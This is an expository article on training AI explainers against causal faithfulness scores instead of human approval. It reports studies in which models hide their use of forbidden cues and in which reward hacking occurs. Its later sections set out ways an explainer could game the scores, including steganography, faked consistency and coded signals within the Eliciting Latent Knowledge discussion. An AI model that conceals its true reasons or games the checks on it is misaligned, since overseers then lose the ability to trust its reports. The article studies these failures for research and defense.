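# Training explainers on causal faithfulness objectives instead of human approval

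## How an explainer is trained and what its explanations are scored against

An explainer is a model that explains why a target model behaved as it did. The two can be the same model, as when a chatbot answers a question and then gives its reasons. In other designs, the explainer is a separate network that reads the target model's inputs and outputs, or its internal activations, and produces a sentence or a list of importance weights.

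Developers usually tune language models by approval training, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. The ratings come from people or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's ratings. Instead of using ratings, researchers in the proposals covered here deliberately change the target model's input or one of its internal activations (an intervention), record whether the output changes, and reward explanations that fit the result.

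*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either without the other. The case for training explainers on faithfulness instead of human approval starts from this distinction. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. The worst outcome may be that a judge mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

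Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. To show that an explanation's helpfulness doesn't measure its faithfulness, they imagined a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions. They concluded that nobody could obtain supervision for faithfulness, which seems right for supervision from people. But causal objectives take their supervision from the target model's behavior under intervention, which a computer can record without anyone judging the explanation's quality.

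### What approval training rewards

A reward model has access to the prompt and the response but not to the computation that produced the response, so a fabricated reason and a true one get the same score if they read equally well. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested a case where giving the true reason means admitting to breaking an instruction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. Each solution is a cue, a hint planted in the prompt whose effect researchers measure by removing it. The reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, but among the correct answers it gave lower scores to those that admitted using the book.

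Even before any optimization, swapping the solution for an unrelated one lowered the model's accuracy by 18.1 points but changed how often it acknowledged the book by only 1.6 points. Ferreira and colleagues then sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgment fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. They also fine-tuned models on reward-model preferences, using two tasks, two reward models and two decoding methods. In seven of the eight comparisons, reliance on the forbidden information increased, while acknowledgment increased less or decreased.

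There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. The instruction forbade using the book, so the reward model was penalizing explanations that admitted to breaking a rule, and the penalty might be weaker without that rule. Also, in the best-of-16 test, the accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution narrowed only a little, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so much of the gain came from picking better answers generally. Still, it is clear enough that the reward model favored explanations that didn't mention the cue.

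Other evidence suggests that approval carries little information about faithfulness even when no rule is involved. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 trained undergraduates predict a classifier's outputs with and without explanations from five methods, and found that the students' quality ratings did not predict which explanations helped. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar way. Their conference slides report a correlation of 0.012 between plausibility and predictive value, and a rank correlation of 0.021. If those figures are typical, optimizing for approval would leave faithfulness roughly unchanged.

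### Three families of causal objective

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read the explanation predicts the target model's output on changed inputs. The observer, called the simulator, can be a person or another model. The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed two tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different, desired one. In Hase and Bansal's version of the second test, the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the new output. This version is easier to run at scale and has become the usual meaning of the term.

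Chen and colleagues gave the test a formula. Let $M(x')$ be the target model's output on a changed input $x'$, let $h_e(x')$ be the simulator's prediction after reading explanation $e$, and let $C^*$ be the set of changed inputs on which the explanation implies some answer. Then

$$\text{precision}(e)=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x')=M(x')\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In their running example GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too. GPT-4 answered that it is not. The explanation is sensible and factually fine, and it scores zero on that question. Across yes-or-no questions of this kind precision came to about 80%, where a coin flip would get 50%.

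An explanation can score high on precision while applying only to a narrow range of inputs, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the changed inputs in $C^*$. They also tested whether a language model can stand in for human simulators. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.486 against 0.504 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance). This matters for training because a reward has to be computed many thousands of times.

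The simulator gets some predictions right without help from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore measures the explanation's contribution by having the simulator $P$ predict twice. The first prediction, $P(x,y,x')$, uses the original input, the original answer and the changed input, and the second, $P(x,y,e,x')$, adds the explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two.

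A second family scores the consistency of explanations across edited inputs. The underlying premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of such decisions should therefore be similar as well. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in an explanation $\Phi$ within a small distance $r$ of the input:

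$$\text{SENS}(\Phi,x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\left\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\right\|.$$

Lower scores are better, and an explainer that prints the same thing for every input gets a perfect score of zero. Measuring consistency can disprove faithfulness but not prove it, so a training objective needs something else alongside it.

The third family, fidelity to measured interventions, compares the size of an effect that the explanation implies with the size that researchers measure. Here an explanation is a list $\phi$ of weights, one per input feature. Yeh and colleagues draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and define

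$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right],$$

where $f$ is the target model's numerical output. The first term is the change that the weights predict and the inner bracket is the change that occurred. Lower infidelity means a better explanation. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives the best possible weights,

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}\left[II^{\top}\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[I\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right],$$

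provided the inverse exists. This is ordinary linear regression of the output changes on the perturbations. The choice of perturbations settles what counts as the right answer, and one particular choice yields the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among features.

Other fidelity scores are computed by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the words named as important are removed (a large drop is good), and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain (a small drop is good). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. For example, suppose a movie-review classifier's confidence rises by 0.8 if a review contains "superb", "excellent"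 or both, and by another 0.1 if it contains "crisp". For a review with all three words, keeping only "superb" lowers confidence by 0.1 and keeping only "crisp" lowers it by 0.8, so sufficiency favors the explanation that names "superb". Deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "crisp" lowers confidence by 0.1, so comprehensiveness favors the explanation that names "crisp". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" does not fully specify a requirement, and that whoever picks a score must justify it by its intended use. A developer who trains an explainer on one of these scores is also choosing which meaning of "faithful" the explainer is trained to meet.

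### How a score becomes a training signal

The simplest way to train an explainer is by imitation. The developer samples several explanations for each input, scores them, and fine-tunes the explainer on the best ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does this and adds rewritten explanations where the samples fail. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies the same idea to importance weights. It removes near-duplicates from a pool of candidate explanations, filters the rest with ten faithfulness metrics, and trains a network to reproduce those that pass. Imitation is stable, but the explainer can learn little beyond the best candidates in the pool.

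If the explanation consists of numbers and the score is a smooth function of them, as with infidelity, the developer can instead differentiate the score and use the gradient to adjust the explainer's parameters. *DeepFaith* uses a loss based on the correlation between weights and measured effects. It adds an imitation loss, weighted to dominate early in training, before imitation stops helping.

Explanations in words break the chain of derivatives, because the explainer picks discrete words and the simulator returns a verdict. Reinforcement learning gets around this. The explainer samples an explanation, receives a score, and shifts probability toward samples that scored well. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, write the score as $\phi(e,y)$, which is high when the explanation $e$ predicts the behavior $y$ (they call it a consistency function, although by the grouping above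 it measures simulatability). The gradient of the loss with respect to the explainer's parameters $\theta$ is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(e,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the question that asks for an explanation. The score itself never needs a derivative.

The cleanest test from Pres and colleagues uses 100 imaginary biased coins. A language model learned to write out flips of each named coin, but it never saw the bias stated for 50 of them. On 40 of those 50, the model was then rewarded for stating a probability of heads $b$ that made its own flips likely. For $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the score is $h\log b+(n-h)\log(1-b)$, which is highest at $b=h/n$, so only the accurate report for a given set of flips gets the top reward. On ten coins left out of this training, the $R^2$ between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Most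 explanations are harder to check than a single number, and scores for ordinary prose depend on a simulator or a judge. Pres and colleagues also point out that training on the same score can change the behavior to match the explanation, so a rising score does not by itself show that the explanations improved.

A developer can also train the explainer to predict measured effects directly, without scoring candidates. The developer runs the interventions in advance, stores the results, and uses supervised learning to train the explainer to output them. A network trained this way is called an amortized explainer if it produces in one pass an attribution that would otherwise take many runs of the target model. The coin experiment included a similar setup, in which a comparison model learned from the true biases of 90 coins. It reached 0.62 on the ten held-out coins, about the same as reinforcement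 learning.

Ferreira and colleagues tried a compromise that kept the approval reward. They removed the cue, checked whether the answer changed, and gave the reward model that result along with the response. The trained model produced fewer misleading explanations in both test settings.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a prompt contains a two-choice question and the line "A professor favors B". The target model answers B with the line and A without it. The explainer might produce a polished argument for B on the merits, or it might say that the target deferred to the professor. A rater who sees only the text gives the argument 8 out of 10 and the second explanation 4, since deference is a poor reason for an answer.

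A simulator then predicts the answer once the line is removed from the prompt. It wrongly predicts B again after reading the argument, which never mentions the professor, but correctly predicts A after reading the admission.

On a different question, the model might answer B with or without the line. The same admission would then be false, and a simulator that relies on it would incorrectly predict A.

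| Effect of the line | Explanation | Approval | Simulator predicts | Model answers without the line | Simulator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed A to B | Argument for B | 8 | B | A | 0 |
| Changed A to B | Admission of deference | 4 | A | A | 1 |
| None | Argument for B | 8 | B | B | 1 |
| None | Admission of deference | 4 | A | B | 0 |

The argument gets the higher approval rating in both cases. The simulator reward ranks the explanations according to whether the line actually affected the answer, so an explainer cannot reliably earn it by always saying that the line did. A fidelity score produces the same rankings as the simulator reward. If the line raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9, an explanation that gives the line no weight has a squared error of 0.49, and one that gives it a weight of 0.7 has an error of zero. If the line has no effect, the first explanation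 has an error of zero and the second has an error of 0.49.

The third row is somewhat suspect. The argument gets the maximum score because it correctly implies that the professor did not matter, but nobody has checked whether the reasons it gives for B are the model's reasons. Subtracting a baseline helps a little. A simulator given no explanation would probably guess B, so the argument added nothing and its net reward is 0. But the same baseline is subtracted for every explanation of that prompt, so a true account of why the model prefers B would also net 0. Distinguishing the two requires changing the inputs that the argument cites.

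### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

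*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. In the extremal kind, optimization moves outside the range where the correlation held. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind with answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, the system being trained manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper left this kind out of its experiments because its models were too weak to do this, but warned that stronger models might be able to.

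Approval training fits the causal pattern well. Fluency and accuracy may go together in explanations that people write sincerely, but training on approval can raise fluency alone. A causal score removes that gap, because fluency by itself does not make a prediction come true. The score still depends on a particular simulator and set of interventions, though, and the third row of the table shows an explanation that satisfies it without being known to be true. The dispute over these methods is about whether this remaining gap is small enough that explainers can be trained on the score without learning to game it.

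## The case for scoring explanations against the model's behavior

Advocates of causal objectives start from the fact that a rater cannot see what caused an answer. When Ferreira and colleagues dropped the rule against using the math book, the reward model gave correct answers high scores whether or not they disclosed use of the book. Disclosure therefore lowered the reward when the rule was in place and did not raise it when the rule was dropped, while more convincing text could raise the score in both cases.

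A developer can test an explanation by using it to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, then running the model on that input. Suppose a model declines a loan application and explains that the applicant's income was too low. A reader would expect a much higher income to change the decision. The developer can check this by running the model again with higher incomes. If the model declines the application at every income, the explanation gets no credit, even if it reads well.

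This comparison needs no human labels and does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the model should rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that tests built on human-provided answers favor explanations that match what people think the model should do. They wanted to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the loan model relied on the applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites the postcode can receive a full causal score, even though a rater might dislike the reason.

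### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues made this argument in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions that required combining several facts. In another, they picked the better of two replies to a post. They explained each answer either before or after giving it. For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, language models wrote ten related questions, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied "yes", "no" or neither as the answer to each one. About 59% of the questions had an implied answer, so roughly six per explanation could be used to compute precision.

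Chen and colleagues tested whether the score could detect bad explanations by making the model justify the opposite answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This supports the claim that the score does not reward fluent but wrong explanations, although a rater who knew the facts might have caught many of them too.

Chen and colleagues found the near-zero correlation between precision and plausibility in a harder comparison, among four explanations of the same question, one from each combination of model and method. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so they were not just noise. However, each explanation's precision score was rough because it was based on only about six usable questions, and this pulls any correlation toward zero. All four explanations also came from fluent models. The result is decent evidence that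 approval fails to pick out the most predictive of several fluent explanations, and weaker evidence about explanations that vary more in quality.

Human opinion enters this version of the test in one place, where annotators used their own common sense to fill gaps in an explanation. If a model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, an annotator infers that it will say the same of pigs. A model that wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores would answer "no" and lose credit, even though its explanation was consistent with its reasoning. Chen and colleagues accepted this because probing the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. They suggested training explainers directly on a language model simulator's score, through reinforcement learning or self-training, since GPT-4's predictions agreed well with people's.

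### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

Ferreira and colleagues kept approval as the reward but gave the reward model causal information it otherwise lacked. Besides the math book, they used a task in which Llama 3.1 8B chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker and a client. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To remove the cue, they replaced the profession with "person." When they picked the best of 16 responses by reward, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

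For training, they sampled ten responses per prompt and used direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the highest-reward response and less likely to produce the lowest-reward one. To indicate to the reward model that the cue had mattered, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the solutions or a stereotype. They tried two rules for when to add it. Under the simple rule, they added it whenever the answers with and without the cue differed. The informed rule also required that the cue pointed to the original answer but not to the answer given without the cue.

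An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue, and gave a different answer when the cue was removed. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Training | Math book, 8B reward model | Math book, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
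| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Approval only | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Approval with simple rule | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Approval with informed rule | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The pronoun results with the larger reward model fit the advocates' argument best. Approval training raised the unfaithful share by about half, and either rule brought it below its starting level. With the smaller reward model, approval training did no harm on pronouns. The math book differences are mostly a few points, and the simple rule did slightly worse than plain approval with the larger reward model. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer, approval training did more damage on the math book. It raised the unfaithful share from about 27% to 34% with either reward model, and the informed rule reversed only a small part of that increase. Adding causal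 information lowered the unfaithful share in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The causal test mattered, and not just the wording, because adding the confession to every response had little effect in a separate best-of-16 test.

Two details complicate the result. The informed rule generally did better on the math book, but it needs the correct answer to each problem, the kind of label that a causal objective is supposed to do without. Ferreira and colleagues also added the confession whether or not the explanation had already admitted using the cue. A model that used the cue therefore faced a penalty even if it was honest, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to stop using the cue. In the best-of-16 pronoun test, the informed rule cut stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, while acknowledgment barely changed, from 30.3% to 29.0%. Much of the improvement came from selecting answers that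 relied less on the stereotype. After training on pronouns, acknowledgment rose from 25.8% to about 30% with the larger reward model, so the method probably also encouraged some candor.

### How much untrained explanations already help

Ferreira and colleagues knew what to test because they had chosen the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such cues are becoming less useful, because newer models increasingly ignore them, which leaves no influence for an explanation to conceal. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they note that Anthropic retired its cue test for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

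Their alternative uses ordinary decisions. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make a two-way choice and explain it, using seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and self-driving car dilemmas. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as simulators. Each simulator saw the original case and a tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. In six of the seven datasets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

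Mayne and colleagues take the difference in accuracy with and without the explanation and divide it by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Mayne and colleagues measure normalized simulatability gain, the improvement in simulators' accuracy from seeing explanations as a share of the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, simulators were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with human users as well as language models and, according to Mayne and colleagues, also found positive results.

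It is less clear how much of the gain comes from a model knowing its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This may be partly because simulators tend to predict changes that don't happen. When the target's answer stayed the same, the simulator Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases, and explanations reduced this to 20.4%. A good argument for the original answer, from any source, might do that just by making the answer seem firmer. The two strongest simulators made fewer such mistakes and gained only about 5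 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

The averages also include some bad failures. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. A rater would probably accept the principle, but this one change to the input shows that the model did not follow it. Mayne and colleagues list figures for ten models. Depending on the model, all five simulators were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases after reading the explanation, though some of those errors may have occurred without it too.

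One finding from Mayne and colleagues seems to conflict with the claim that approval training makes explanations less faithful. They measured the gain at successive stages of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models, and it generally rose after pretraining, through stages that included preference optimization. The two results are compatible if approval training reduces faithfulness mainly when the true reason would look bad to raters, as it would in the math book case but usually would not for a heart disease diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness where a model has an incentive to mislead.

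Mayne and colleagues propose simulatability as a training objective partly because even the best models' explanations achieve only about a third of the possible improvement in predicting the models' behavior. Other researchers have already fine-tuned models to report internal information more accurately, so explanations may be trainable too. Mayne and colleagues also expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If so, explanations will less often be part of how a model reaches its answer, and developers will need another way to keep them accurate. Hase and Potts released their method for training on simulatability the same day as Mayne and colleagues' paper.

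### What the argument assumes

The simulator has to use the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, points out that it is hard to stop people from predicting with their own knowledge of the world instead. A simple model shows why this matters for training. Suppose a simulator follows the explanation a fraction $\lambda$ of the time and otherwise ignores it, with accuracy $a$. If following explanation $e$ gives accuracy $p(e)$, the expected reward is $\lambda p(e)+(1-\lambda)a$, and the difference between two explanations is

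$$\lambda\left[p(e_1)-p(e_2)\right].$$

A simulator that follows the explanation one time in five therefore leaves only a fifth of the difference as training signal. Subtracting a baseline removes $a$ from score comparisons across prompts but does not restore the lost signal. If the wording gives away the answer, even a simulator that uses the explanation fully can get little information about the reasons.

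The interventions also have to test the reasons that the explanation gives. Otherwise a false explanation can pass, as the argument for B might have when the professor's line had no effect. If an intervention changes the question too much, the explanation may not contain enough information to predict the new answer. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model whose explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. A simulator can't use this to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate for the bill. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases. One earlier method changed a woman in her sixties who had reached menopause at 40 or later into a woman in her thirties with the same history. Real records avoid this, but they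 exist only for some tasks and may not include the change that would expose a false explanation.

Finally, the target model has to behave consistently enough to predict. If it answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise, no predictor can expect to exceed 60% accuracy, and an explanation that correctly reports the uncertainty gets no extra credit. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling answers repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual explanations reached about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall. It can still make individual rewards wrong, because Ferreira and colleagues' simple rule attributes any difference between two answers to the cue, even one that arose by chance.

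If the explainer and the target are the same model, training the explainer can also change the target. Each update may make the recorded answers outdated, so the developer must run the interventions again. Scoring against a frozen copy avoids these reruns, but the explanations then describe the copy, and the model that users talk to may already behave differently.

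## The case that gaming moves to the new score

Skeptics can accept that causal scores catch bad explanations and still expect the scores to fail as rewards. A developer can run only a finite number of tests, and training raises the probability of any explanation that passes them, including unfaithful ones. Two explanations that lead the simulator to the same predictions on every tested input earn the same reward, even if only one is true. The explainer then learns whichever is easier to produce.

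Wang and Huang (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They claim to prove from five axioms, including finite evaluation and limited resources, that an optimized AI system will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. If so, an explainer would put too little effort into reporting causes that no intervention tests.

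*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems, proved by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, about how closely a score has to match the real goal. A score is hackable if some change in the explainer's behavior would raise the score but lower faithfulness. If the explainer can mix its outputs in any proportion, every score is hackable unless it rates all behaviors the same or ranks them exactly as faithfulness does.

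For example, suppose three explanations have true faithfulness of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the score ranks them correctly but gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. An explainer that gives the best explanation 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both measures. Switching to this mixture from the middle explanation raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers faithfulness from 0.9 to 0.6. If the explainer must always give the same one of the three, no switch can raise the score while lowering faithfulness. The second theorem generalizes this last case to any finite set of behaviors. Under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable score that differs from the true goal.

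The same example shows why hackability alone doesn't settle the matter. With more training, the explainer would always give the best explanation, and there the two measures agree. Skeptics need the stronger claim that a false explanation can score as well as a true one and is easier to find. An explainer could raise its score without becoming more faithful in four ways:

- It can carry the answer, so that the simulator predicts the target's output without learning the reasons.
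- It can exploit the interventions, by being accurate only about the kinds of change that the developer tests.
- It can exploit the simulator, with wording that produces correct predictions from that simulator but would mislead another reader.
- It can change the target model, if the two share parameters, so that the behavior comes to match the explanation.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) deliberately gamed a pair of deletion scores, raising their sum for randomly highlighted words from −0.05 to 0.77 without changing the highlights.

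### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge argument

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a similar problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Under some plans, the camera would show a diamond even though a thief had taken it. To predict that video, the predictor would need to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A second network, the reporter, reads that state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter is an explainer in the sense used here.

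Developers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. A direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal information into an answer, does well on these cases. So does a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and the training data contains no such cases, so both get the same loss. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

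Causal objectives don't use human labels, so an explainer gains nothing by copying people's beliefs about the target. It could instead game the score by working out what the target will do under the likely interventions, then writing whatever explanation leads the simulator to predict that behavior, even if the explanation is false. The explainer would have to know the target's behavior well to do this, which takes more knowledge than winning human approval with fluent writing.

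Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters for inconsistent answers across inputs. In one example, a thief will take the diamond unless the system stops him, and some plans include a memory operation that people can see but don't understand. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to camera tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defense, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would assign 1% to each, so when the diamond looks safe, they would consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two were independent, both would occur about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports them as independent, so a penalty on this negative correlation would favor it.

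The counterexample is a reporter trained to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers, finds questions where those answers would be suspiciously correlated, and adjusts the answers in the opposite direction. This requires identifying where people's understanding is wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice as complex as people's understanding might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times as complex as that understanding, faking consistency takes less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

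The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reported on a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions. Many contestants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers were useful to a second AI, most often one that tried to guess the predictor's internal activations. This is close to rewarding an explainer for a simulator's accuracy. The simple counterexample is that the reporter could use steganography, hiding the activations in the phrasing of ordinary-looking answers or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check.

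Contestants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter could then hide information in details that the consistency rules do not determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would fix that case, but the evidence may also not determine whether someone tampered with the camera. The Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and gave prizes to proposals that could fail only in this way.

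Rewarding answers for being useful to a person works even less well. A human simulator's answers assume that the world works as people expect, so people make better predictions from those answers than from the truth. Simulatability scores might have a similar bias toward explanations that fit the predictor's assumptions.

One contest proposal used interventions. The developer chooses a counterfactual, such as the diamond being gone, and finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say so. The developer then reruns the later computation and asks the reporter further questions, and a person judges whether the answers are consistent. A reporter could cheat by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's state and acting as a human simulator as long as that part looks normal. It treats any alteration to that part as a coded message naming the counterfactual, and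 answers as a person would if the counterfactual were true. Writing the message takes only a tiny change, so the search for the smallest change would select it, and the reporter's answers would pass.

It is less clear how much this applies to actual training. Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposal if they could describe any coherent situation where it failed, however unlikely. They therefore showed that nobody has a guarantee against a cheating reporter, but not that training would produce one. Their counterexamples also tend to require honest translation to be hard. When an explainer only has to report whether one cue changed an answer, the honest report is short, and an elaborate deception could easily be harder to learn.

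### Self-consistency

Most faithfulness tests edit a model's input or its written reasoning and check whether the outputs are still consistent. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their objection applies even if nobody trains on the score.

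One study compared eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% on a test of step-by-step reasoning written before the answer to 65% on a test of explanations written after it. That range somewhat overstates the disagreement because it mixes two kinds of explanation, but the five tests of step-by-step reasoning still ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on each of those five. Its answers didn't change when the tests made their edits, so it passed tests in which the answer should stay the same and failed tests in which it should change. The tests clearly don't all measure the same thing, although one of them could still track faithfulness.

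Researchers still use tests of this kind. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits an explanation to support a different answer and gives it to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that follows any explanation it is given would pass every time, whether or not its original explanation was true.

An unfaithful model can pass a self-consistency test because nobody has tried the edit that would expose it. Suppose the loan model from the earlier example declines low-income applicants only if they live in a certain postcode. An explanation that cites income alone will keep passing until someone changes the postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank make this point about passing results in general and compare testing a model to a police interrogation that may take many hours to uncover a contradiction. More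 varied interventions would help.

In other cases, no change to the input would expose a false explanation. A model might say that it adds the digits of a number below 100 to check whether the number is divisible by nine, when it actually uses a memorized list. The explanation correctly predicts the model's answer for every such number, so showing that it is false would require evidence about the model's internals.

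Parcalabescu and Frank also worry that a model may produce its answers and its explanations through different internal pathways, perhaps with no shared parameters. This seems a weaker reason for doubt, because a separate explainer shares no parameters with its target and its reports can still be true. Different pathways make errors more likely, but a report's faithfulness depends on whether it is right about the target.

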